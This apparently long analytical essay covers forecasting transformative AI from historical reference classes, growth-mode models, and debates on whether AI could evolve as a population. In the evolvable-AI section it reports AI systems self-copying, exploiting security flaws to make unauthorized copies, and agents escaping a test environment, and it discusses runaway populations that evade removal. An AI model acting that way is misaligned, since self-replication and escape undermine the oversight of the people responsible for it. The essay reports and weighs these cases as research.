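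### What this leaves for AI

If life's transitions were hard steps, their dates reflect how long Earth stays habitable and how many steps there were, so there is no underlying trend to extend to AI. Observer selection also applies only to steps up to the present, because people can ask about AI whether or not it ever arrives. If powerful AI were also a hard step, observer selection wouldn't shorten the wait for it, and the expected wait would be billions of years. Few people who have watched AI develop since 2012 would find that plausible. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson likewise thinks humanity now faces only short delays and steps that succeed or fail at the first attempt.

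If Mills and colleagues are right, past transitions happened when conditions allowed. A forecaster would then want to know what AI still lacks, such as enough chips, enough electricity or a research idea, and how long each will take to supply. A lack of oxygen may have delayed complex cells by two billion years, but the length of that delay doesn't help with this estimate.

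## Choosing a reference class and reasoning from very few cases

Anyone who forecasts AI from history has to decide which part of history to use, and different choices give very different answers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 70-year-old customer who cycles every day and has had cancer will die within a year. In the insurer's records, 2% of all 70-year-olds died within a year, compared with 1% of those who cycled every day and 6% of those who had had cancer. The insurer could look only at 70-year-olds who fit both descriptions, but it may have records for just eleven of them, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

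Hájek notes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that people usually see the reference class problem as a flaw in the view that probabilities are frequencies, but he argues that the main rival accounts share it, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Calling a 30% chance of explosive growth a personal judgement therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because that judgement still depends on what the forecaster compares AI with.

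The reference class problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small in that situation, though they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check which grouping best predicted last year's deaths, but nobody can run that check on the arrival of transformative AI.

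### Five classes and their forecasts

If AI belongs with the major evolutionary transitions, the record is eight events in about four billion years, assuming they are one kind of event at all. At that rate, the chance of another in any given century is about one in five million. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from two events in the same record, the origin of life and the start of human design. He concludes that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

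Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) uses growth-mode changes instead. On that record, he thinks another shift is perhaps overdue and would take a few years at most, leaving the economy doubling every week to month. The timing depends heavily on whether one counts years or doublings of world product. Two shifts in two million years give a chance of about one in 10,000 per century, while a simple model based on doublings gives about 29%.

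General-purpose technologies are those that most of the economy ends up using, such as steam power and electricity. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, links them to the breaks that Philippon found in productivity growth around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The last two fit railways and the electrification of factories, but the cause of the first is unclear. Philippon suggests that the chance of such a break is roughly 0.5% to 1% a year, which implies a 39% to 63% chance of at least one in a century.

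A break of this kind would change much less than a new growth mode. In Philippon's model, productivity rises by a constant amount each year. If it stands at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% now but by only 1% once it reaches 200. A break that raised the yearly gain from 2 to 4 at that point would only bring growth back to 2%. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that the data favour this model over exponential growth, even when the model is given a low prior probability. The Roots of Progress argues that purely random breaks are an unsatisfying explanation, because growth has sped up so much over the long run. This complaint seems fair, since if breaks came at a constant rate and each added the same amount to the yearly gain, productivity would rise only with the square of time.

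Hanson has also compared AI with new technologies in general. In an older conversation with AI Impacts, he said that most innovation consists of many small steps, that the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The comparison with earlier booms has held up poorly, since none of them produced AI that could prove famous mathematical conjectures. He may still be right about small steps, but that would only tell us how smoothly AI will progress, which doesn't settle how far it will go.

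The most sceptical forecasts use past predictions of upheaval as the reference class. Yudkowsky describes an online critic who put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world" and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Even if every past prediction failed, that wouldn't justify a forecast of exactly zero. A standard rule for estimating a chance from s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives about 1% after 100 failures. A reply in *Meta question here* objects that changing such a class slightly reverses the result, and that the same method would give almost any developing technology a chance near zero.

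This class also leaves out upheavals that did happen. Farming and industry transformed the world, but hardly anyone predicted them, so they don't count as successful predictions. And the class can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

| Reference class | Record | Chance of another within a century | What it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological transitions | Eight in 4 billion years | 1 in 5 million | No growth rate to go by |
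| Growth-mode changes | Two in 2 million years | 1 in 10,000 by years, 29% by doublings | An economy that doubles in weeks |
| General-purpose technologies | Three breaks since about 1650 | 39–63% | Larger yearly gains, but no explosion |
| All new technologies | Thousands, of which very few changed the growth rate | Very small for any one technology | Mostly small steps |
| Predictions of upheaval | No successes, on the critic's count | About 1% after 100 failures | Nothing unusual |

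Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. AI could easily matter as much as electricity and still not start a new growth mode. A forecaster who wants one number for transformative AI might average the classes' forecasts, weighting each one, but choosing the weights requires asking what AI is like and what it could do, which is the kind of reasoning a reference class was supposed to replace.

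### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson argues for the outside view on the grounds that people forecast badly when they reason from details. Errors accumulate quickly. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, the whole scenario has only a 35% chance. Hanson also expects people to make excuses for why their case is exceptional, as they did about internet companies in the 1990s.

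Experiments support him on everyday tasks. In one that Yudkowsky describes, people who wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished.

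Yudkowsky accepts these results but denies that they support Hanson's use of the method. A student's next essay is about as similar to the last ten as those ten are to one another, so forecasting it is like drawing one more ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn. Self-improving AI, however, differs from farming and animal brains in a great many ways. He adds that when everyone has a different "obvious" reference class, they are probably extrapolating too far, and he calls the resulting dispute over which class to use "reference class tennis".

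His other objection comes from economics. For years, American data showed a fairly stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the central bank tried to exploit it by tolerating more inflation, employers and workers came to expect higher prices and the old relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters can't rely on a past pattern once the conditions behind it change, and that they need a model of the decisions that produced it.

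Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, in the loose sense that computing speed doubles about every 18 months. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart continued this trend unchanged past the point where a cheap computer was as powerful as a billion brains. Human engineers produced the trend, he argued, so engineers who ran on computers should produce a faster one. If their speed kept pace with the hardware, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that nine, and the next four and a half, and speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the three-year figure, but he believes that progress would speed up a good deal and that a forecaster who simply extends the old curve will predict too little progress.

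The Lucas critique works well against anyone who assumes the last century's growth trend will continue after AI researchers arrive. It is less clearly a problem for Hanson, whose cases are times when an old pattern broke. He assumes that one break will resemble another, not that the industrial growth rate will continue. But the causes of the breaks may have little in common, in which case their sizes are weak evidence about the size of the next one. Yudkowsky's alternative is a model of causes with no measured quantities, so it can predict the direction of a change but not its size. He concedes this, and says that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

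Hanson replied in the comments that the inside and outside views differ only in degree. He cares about whether a forecaster's concepts have proved useful elsewhere and how long a chain of inference they need. He also denied that he was trying to end the discussion, since he had spent a lot of time on other arguments about AI. Yudkowsky answered that people usually search for a reference class that supports what they already believe and then present the result as if it were neutral.

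The term "outside view" is part of the trouble. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people now use it not only for reference classes but also for analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias, suspicion of anything that sounds weird, and even plain intuition. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method used. The experiments on planning support comparison with many similar cases, but they don't automatically support the other methods. In these more specific terms, Kurzweil extrapolates a trend, Yudkowsky draws an analogy between AI and the first replicator, and Hanson uses a reference class, though a very small one.

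Kokotajlo opens with someone's claim that people have to rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff. He thinks this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. That seems right, since the lack of precedents makes every method less reliable, including the outside view.

### What a few speed-up factors can support

Hanson expresses his speed-up factors as powers of two, so an exponent of 7.3 means a speed-up of about 158 times. His CES model gives exponents of 7.3 for the change from animal brains to hunting, 7.9 for the change to farming and 7.2 for the change to industry. Because these exponents are close, his forecasts of the next doubling time range only from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

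Three numbers that happen to be close together don't justify that precision. To see how much they do justify, suppose that the powers of two are independent draws from one normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. A 95% prediction interval for the next draw is then:

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the n past values and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t corrects for how poorly a small sample estimates the spread. It is close to 2 for a large sample, but 4.3 for three values and 12.7 for two. With Hanson's three values, m is 7.47 and s is 0.38, so the interval is 7.47 ± 1.88. The next speed-up factor would then lie between 2^5.59 and 2^9.35, or about 48 and 650.

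| Past values used | 95% interval for the next speed-up factor | Doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| CES model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 48 to 650 | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| CES model without brains: 7.9, 7.2 | 0.9 to 39,000 | 85 minutes to 7 years |
| Four exponentials: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | A 30-fold slowdown to a speed-up of over 40,000 | 3 hours to about 480 years |

The interval in the top row is still informative, because growth even at its slow end would be faster than any in economic history. But the interval depends on including animal brains, which were not an economy. Without them, it includes almost everything from no change to an economy that doubles several times a day.

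That interval is so wide because two values, even two as close as 7.9 and 7.2, are too few to show how much speed-ups vary. The middle of the forecast hardly changes. On the same assumptions, there is a 50% chance that the next factor lies between about 120 and 290. A forecaster who trusts the assumptions can still treat a hundredfold speed-up as a sensible central guess, but can't rely on it.

The assumptions are hard to trust, though. The normal distribution allows a new mode to grow more slowly than the old one, as the last row of the table shows. This makes no sense in Hanson's model, because a slower mode that starts out smaller could never overtake the economy. One could choose a distribution that excludes slower modes, but two or three values are too few to show which distribution is right.

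A weaker assumption is that past and future values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape. The next value would then be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With three past values there are four places, two of which are outside the past range, so the next speed-up factor has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of Hanson's three. With only the two economic cases, the chance is two in three. Hanson would need 39 past transitions for their range to have a 95% chance of containing the next value.

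Yudkowsky rejects even this weaker assumption. He lists many human and natural processes in which investment produced results at different rates. For example, exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only steady gains in rating, while chip makers' growing investment made chips exponentially faster. He argues that these rates have their own causes and aren't random draws from a common pool, so a forecaster learns more by asking why they differ than by counting them.

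### Why fitted numbers are weaker than observations

Each speed-up used in the calculation is a ratio of two estimated doubling times. The doubling times for hunting, farming and industry come from fitting a curve with eight adjustable parameters, partly to guesses about ancient populations, and the one for animal brains comes from trends in fossils. The prediction interval ignores errors in these estimates, so it is too narrow even if all its other assumptions hold.

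The values also aren't independent. Farming's doubling time of 909 years appears in two of the three ratios, once as the new mode and once as the old. If it was really 700 years, the speed-up at farming rises from 7.9 to 8.3 and the one at industry falls from 7.2 to 6.8. The average barely changes, but the 95% interval widens from 48–650 to about 12–2,600. An error of that size is quite possible, given how little anyone knows about population before 1500.

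The figure for industry assumes a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world has never sustained. With a doubling time of 20 years, close to recent experience, the speed-up at industry falls to 5.5. The 95% interval then runs from less than 2 to around 9,000, even with brains included.

This dependence on the fit is especially clear in the four-exponential model, which has four speed-ups instead of three for the same history. Another observed case would normally make a forecast more precise, but this one appeared only because Hanson chose a different formula.

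### Erdil's waiting-time model

Ege Erdil uses the same record to forecast when the next shift will come. In Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an entry in an essay contest on AI progress, he measures the time between shifts in doublings of world product rather than years. The hunting era lasted about 8.9 doublings and the farming era about 7.5. These two figures come from different versions of Hanson's model, but the choice of version makes almost no difference. The industrial era has lasted about 10 doublings so far.

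The model assumes that a shift has the same chance of happening during every doubling, so waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Let λ be the rate of shifts per doubling. The two completed waits and the unfinished one have a combined likelihood of:

λe^(−8.9λ) × λe^(−7.5λ) × e^(−10λ) = λ²e^(−26.4λ)

Erdil starts with a standard "uninformative" assumption that gives each λ a weight of 1/λ. Multiplying this by the likelihood and averaging over all values of λ gives the chance that no shift happens in the next x doublings:

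(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For two doublings, or about 40 years at present growth, this is 86%, leaving a 14% chance of a shift. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which makes very long waits much more likely. The table compares both with a simpler version that fixes λ at 0.1, as if the rate were known.

| Doublings from now | Years, at 20 per doubling | Exponential, rate uncertain | Exponential, rate fixed at 0.1 | Pareto |
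|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 14% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 100 | 29% | 39% | 10% |
| 7 | 140 | 38% | 50% | 13% |
| 11 | 220 | 50% | 67% | 18% |

The essay's median wait of about seven more doublings comes from the fixed rate. The full exponential model gives about 11, and the Pareto model gives about 175, by which time output would have grown by a factor with 53 digits. Erdil prefers the exponential model because the Pareto model assigns so much weight to growth that is probably physically impossible. That is a good reason, but it doesn't come from the two observed waits, which can't show which model is right. The choice of distribution changes the chance of a shift within a century by a factor of about three.

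Erdil used the result to criticize more confident forecasts, such as one Karnofsky had reported that gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2055, based on how much computing power AI might need to match a brain. Raising the chance of a shift within two doublings from 14% to 50% requires evidence about six times as likely if the shift is that close as if it isn't. Erdil thought the evidence from AI at the time fell far short of this. But a factor of six isn't enormous. A commenter on *Phase Transitions and AGI* replied that such sparse historical information is a weak starting point and that direct evidence about AI could easily outweigh it. AI now does part of the research that produces its successors, and a forecaster could reasonably think this alone provides much of that sixfold evidence.

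A constant chance per doubling also means that a shift can never be overdue. Ten doublings of industrial growth without a shift lower the model's average estimate of the rate from about 12% to 8% per doubling. Hanson instead took them as a sign that a new mode might be late. The two completed waits, of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, are some evidence for his reading, because two draws from an exponential distribution would be that close together only about 9% of the time. Modes may tend to last about eight doublings, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

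Hanson's paper suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode could instead be proportional to the size of the economy. An economy growing at a steady rate produces about as much in each doubling as in all the earlier doublings of that mode combined. A shift would then be roughly twice as likely in each doubling as in the one before, rather than equally likely in all of them.

The model also depends on clear dates for when each mode began. Another commenter pointed to estimates that the British economy grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2% from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6%, output doubles in just over a century, much faster than in other farming societies, so it is unclear whether the shift to industry had already begun by 1476. After looking at the figures, Erdil conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

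Holtz's more basic objection is that farming and industry, the only two transitions the essay uses from all of human history, may just be large events with separate causes. If so, there is no rate λ to estimate and no basis for saying when a third shift is due. Holtz suspects that people call the two transitions "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some simple law lies behind them.

Erdil answers that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, and that every forecast needs some model. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats steady growth as the safe default, but it doesn't show that the waits come from one process. Erdil also agrees that the essay's evidence isn't enough to justify the word "phase". Holtz's objection therefore undermines the 14% and 29% figures without replacing them.

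### What two or three cases can show

A very small sample is much better at disproving a universal claim than at supporting an estimate. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but it doesn't show what share of swans are black. Similarly, the rise in growth around the industrial revolution refutes the claim that large accelerations can't happen. Someone who believed that claim in 1700 would have had centuries of slow growth as evidence and would still have been wrong. Hanson admits that his two-week doubling time seems fantastic, but argues that an accurate forecast of industrial growth would have seemed just as fantastic to farmers.

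Erdil's model gives a rough estimate of the rate of such shifts. If they occur at a steady rate, two of them in about 26 doublings leave only a 3% chance that the rate is below 1% per doubling. A 90% interval for the rate runs from about 1.3% to 18%, which is too wide to support a plan for any particular decade. But a forecaster who gives a large acceleration one chance in 10,000 this century can't defend that number by saying that one would be unprecedented.

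Such a forecaster needs some other reason, perhaps that the economy is close to physical limits, or that the earlier shifts depended on things that can happen only once, such as the first use of fossil fuels. Davidson's ignorance perspective uses history only in this modest way, so most of the objections to Hanson's numbers do not undermine it.

We can learn even less from two cases about what would cause the next shift. Erdil gives a 65% chance that it would be AI, if a shift comes within about a century. That estimate comes from looking at today's technologies rather than from the waiting-time model. Erdil finds no other serious candidate but allows for one that nobody can see yet, noting that industry wasn't growing particularly fast in 1400 either.

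## Whether AI would be a major transition in the biologists' sense

The record of eight biological transitions in four billion years bears on AI only if AI could become another one. Szathmáry, who helped draw up the original list, thinks it could. In April 2026 he and two colleagues warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems may soon form a new evolving population. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has a different proposal, in which people and AI merge into a joint individual. Evidence for one proposal isn't evidence for the other, because the first requires AI that reproduces and the second requires people and AI to reproduce as a unit.

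### AI as a new evolving population

Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its differences, and reproduces more or less successfully because of them. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), Rob Brooks writes that AI already meets these conditions because developers can copy models, the copies can differ, and people reuse the ones that perform well. These conditions are easy to meet, though, and maize also meets them.

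*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two kinds of scenario by who selects the variants. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which variants are good and control their reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, nobody does either, and the variants that are best at spreading become more common.

Ecosystem selection already exists on a small scale. In Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human supervision. Such worlds have produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites, but their programs stay confined to a sandbox.

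Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry that AI research is getting closer to this. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. Because the agents write code, a better agent can also be better at producing its successors.

If such a population escaped human control, it would be hard to remove. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares imperfect controls to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. If a clean-up deleted 99.9% of the copies and the rest survived because they could avoid detection, the survivors would multiply, and the same clean-up would hardly affect their descendants. The programs wouldn't need to be very intelligent to do harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it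 infects.

Even a runaway population might not count as a major transition. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that have become lineages of their own, spreading from animal to animal and evolving. Neither of Szathmáry's lists of major transitions includes these new populations.

The case for AI as a major transition is stronger when based on inheritance, because AI lineages would pass on code and trained models instead of genes. But AI wouldn't meet the narrow definition, because programs that only copy themselves don't join into a larger reproducing unit. Brooks adds that the trends in AI that resemble a major transition, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

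### Whether AI is domesticated

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 that AI is domesticated. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the case at greater length. Together with Simon Friederich, he had already argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, according to the abstract in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). People decide which AI systems to copy, and they mostly prefer helpful and obedient ones. Boudry thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description, because tests chosen by people largely determine which agents reproduce.

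Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think comparing AI to livestock is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred sheep for wool, and woollier sheep are no harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people's advantage in that ability lets them keep control. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength haven't made them harder to control. This example is weak, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while current agents write code and operate computers. But Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't by itself give a system an interest in reproducing.

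The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Users may select for engagement or for evading filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming, while Boudry compares it to medieval crops, which thousands of farmers bred without any central plan. Boudry's argument about what to call it is stronger, but someone who breeds agents to evade filters is selecting for a trait that makes them harder to control, and could lose control of them.

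In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that even breeders can fail, because they will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. A thousand tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. If people used that system a million times a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That's true, but a faulty model, unlike a badly bred dog, may be running in millions of copies.

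The most direct evidence in the reply by Müller and colleagues comes from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorized copies by exploiting security flaws. A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* also points to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cases make it hard to accept Boudry's description of AI as totally domesticated. But an evolving population also needs copies that survive without human help, differ from one another and pass on their differences for many generations. None of these cases shows that, and Müller and colleagues agree that the self-copying is not yet a result of evolution.

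Boudry concedes that self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, would be very hard to eradicate, and should be illegal to release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which defenders catch up before the damage becomes catastrophic. But he rejects the claim that current methods have brought the world to the verge of this. Müller and colleagues don't offer a date either. They appeal to the precautionary principle and say that guesses about timing deserve only "restrained confidence".

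Without agreed measurements, the two sides could go on disagreeing about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of any system built from AI agents:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or merging models
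- whether rewards, sales or survival favour some variants over others
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of descent and to meet conditions before release, such as no unsupervised self-deployment. They call these conditions thresholds but don't give numbers for them. One threshold could be based on the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without human help. A population can sustain itself only if that number is at least one, and knowing it would help with forecasting as well as regulation.

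### A simulated market

Most of this debate is about what could happen in principle, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put 20 agents in a market and asked them to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

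Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another charged an agent one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt reworded that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third version, they removed and copied agents at random. They ran each version ten times.

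| Market | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

With fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and prompts that asked for careful work became more common. With token charges, the prompts that spread included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no memory and nobody told them how the market worked or whether their answers were right.

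Accuracy also rose in the random control, though the change was not statistically significant, so rewording alone may have improved the prompts somewhat. Selection therefore can't be credited with the whole rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence that selection had an effect, because accuracy rose in the control.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes that had no such control. Agents played a game about giving, and the more successful half of each generation passed advice to the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o, so the result of selection may depend on the underlying model.

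The market experiment weakens Boudry's case in one respect. Its rules never rewarded wrong answers, but charging for tokens produced them, because the model is less accurate when it writes less. Breeding can therefore produce traits that the breeder did not select for. But the experiment was still breeding, since the experimenters removed and copied the agents, and a customer who checked the answers would have noticed the problem. The underlying model also never changed, so selection found instructions that made better or worse use of its existing abilities rather than evolving new ones.

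### A joint human–AI individual

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposes a transition in individuality like the origin of the complex cell. Rainey considers it highly improbable that people will come to live like bees in a hive, but he thinks a partnership with AI is much easier to bring about.

Selection can act on such partnerships between people and AI only if they vary, reproduce, and pass on traits that affect their success. People already have children who resemble them, but their AI devices do not reproduce. Rainey suggests that a law or custom could fill this gap by requiring every child to receive a device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it. The child would then inherit both the parent's genes and the algorithms shaped by the parent's use, without anyone having to put AI into human eggs or sperm.

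Rainey calls such an outside rule a scaffold, and illustrates it with bacteria. His colleagues mixed a red strain and a green strain in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived.

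The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate, but the procedure made whole communities compete. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour mutants that keep the mixture balanced on their own, making the rule unnecessary. Theoretical models support this, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

Rainey acknowledges that much of this would apply to any useful object that parents hand down, including hammers. He argues that AI differs because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so each can adapt to the other quickly.

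Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg propose a looser version in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). In the introduction, which Bownds (2025) reprints, they imagine a worldwide AI that doesn't replicate but becomes deeply embedded in society. People would reproduce and supply energy, and AI would coordinate their memory and decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and people's growing reliance on AI. In a passage that C C (2025) quotes on a science forum, Rainey and Hochberg concede that the comparison with the complex cell is imperfect because AI did not begin as an independent lineage.

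In his 2026 paper, Rainey explains why dependence on AI alone isn't enough for a major transition. If nobody could hold a job or find a partner without AI, but everyone used the same few systems, AI would strongly affect who had children. But each child would grow up with the same AI as everyone else, so there would be no distinct family lines of people and AI for selection to act on. Rainey places today's large language models roughly in this category. They can change how selection acts on people, but no human–AI unit reproduces.

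He describes two ways to cross that line. AI lineages that already reproduce could form partnerships with people, or parents could pass AI on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal. Companies, which compete but don't normally have offspring, might offer another route. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff, creating a daughter company that resembled its parent. Rainey warns that people might not be in charge of the result. In the complex cell, the bacterium ended up under the control of the nucleus, and under the theory, the partner that started the process need not end up in control.

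The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that AI already marks a major transition. He sees the history of life largely as a series of mergers in which simpler things combine into larger and more capable wholes, and he includes people and their technology in that history. This is a reasonable description of how much people and machines depend on each other, but their relationship doesn't meet Rainey's test of joint reproduction. If mutual dependence were enough, our relationships with wheat, cattle and steam engines would make farming and industry major transitions too. The category would then include so many kinds of change that a forecaster would learn very little from knowing that AI belonged to it.

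### What the definition leaves out

Biologists don't use speed as a criterion for major transitions, so if they agreed that AI was one, forecasters still could not infer when it would have its main effects, how fast the economy would grow or how long takeoff would last.

A transition to Rainey's joint individual could be slow. If people inherit AI from their parents, a generation lasts about 25 years. If one in 10,000 families had an especially good human–AI partnership and left 10% more descendants per generation than the others, those families would need about 97 generations, or 2,400 years, to make up half the population. The AI itself could improve much faster, and companies could copy themselves more often than families do. But a transition that fully met the biologists' definition could be too slow to matter for any forecast about this century.

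Living things mostly have to wait for useful random mutations, but those who claim AI will evolve quickly argue that it could change in other ways too. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could inherit what earlier versions learned and improve themselves by design. Brooks adds that they could take useful code from unrelated systems, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

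In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) quantify the first two advantages. In their model, the environment changes and a population's old behaviour no longer fits it well, so the population grows more slowly than it could. They count the generations until 99% of this shortfall in growth rate is gone.

| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Natural selection only | 145 |
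| Offspring also inherit what their parents learned | 22 |
| Each generation also tries one new variant of its behaviour | 6.2 |
| Each generation tries ten variants and keeps the best | 3.9 |

In this example, only one individual in 10,000 starts with the ideal behaviour. Its descendants gain on the rest by about 8% per generation, so natural selection needs more than 100 generations just to make them common. With inherited learning, the others close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. After 22 generations, the gap is a tenth of its original size and the loss is about a hundredth of its original size, because the loss depends on the square of the gap. Trying one variant closes another quarter of the gap on average before learning begins. A single variant can close at most half the gap, so even unlimited search would take three generations to shrink the gap to a tenth.

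These figures depend on the values Lo and Zhao chose, and they count generations, not years. 6.2 generations take about a year and a half if each is a new model that takes three months, but about six hours if each is a rewritten prompt that takes an hour to test. Their model also describes a population approaching a fixed target, and assumes that every variant moves towards it. Lo and Zhao show that when the evaluator has the wrong target, more search only gets the system to that target faster.

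When an AI improves itself without a fixed target, each improvement may be harder than the last, and the model doesn't cover that case. A forecaster would need to measure how long each round of improvement takes, how much it gains and how quickly the gains shrink. Those measurements would be equally useful whether or not biologists classed AI as a major transition.

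## Whether AI could start a new growth mode

Economic theory gives a better reason than biology does to compare AI with farming and industry, because economists can use growth models to calculate growth rates. In most of these models, growth is slow partly because workers are scarce and can't be produced on demand. AI that could do all the work people do would remove that limit. Economists disagree about what would happen if AI could do most but not all of the work, and about how fast companies could build replacements for workers.

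### Workers that companies can build

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, because a factory owner who sells more can buy more machines. Workers used to be accumulable too, when extra food meant more surviving children, but in rich countries that link broke in the late nineteenth century. A standard formula for output shows why this matters:

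Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 23%, and it takes ten times as much capital to double output. Each new machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to run it, so investment alone can't keep such an economy growing.

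Now suppose AI systems can do everything workers do, so L counts people and AI together. Companies can then spend part of their revenue on more of both inputs. Doubling K and L doubles output, which pays for the next doubling, so growth no longer slows down even if technology never improves. If some AI workers do research, technology also improves, and each doubling of the inputs more than doubles output.

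In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how strong this second effect has to be. They use an estimate for the American economy in which doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%. If doubling all accumulable inputs (those that investment can increase) also doubles output directly, the total effect is a 2.5-fold increase, and growth accelerates hyperbolically. If a shortage of land or some other fixed input limits the direct effect to 1.5-fold, the total is only 1.9-fold and growth slows. The break-even point is a direct effect of about 1.6-fold, or an exponent of 0.68 on the accumulable inputs.

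A narrower version of the loop involves only AI software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI does research as well as a person can. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles the software's efficiency. The 25% figure for the whole economy is far below that threshold, but AI software may be easier to improve than technology in general. Ord points out that this is a model of a growing workforce, since the AI needs less computing power over time but doesn't become more intelligent.

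In this theory, AI restores the old link from output to workers rather than repeating what farming or industry did. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the theory also explains why long-run growth has never been much above 3% a year, since that is about as fast as human populations grow. With AI, the limit would depend on how fast companies could build chips, power stations and robots.

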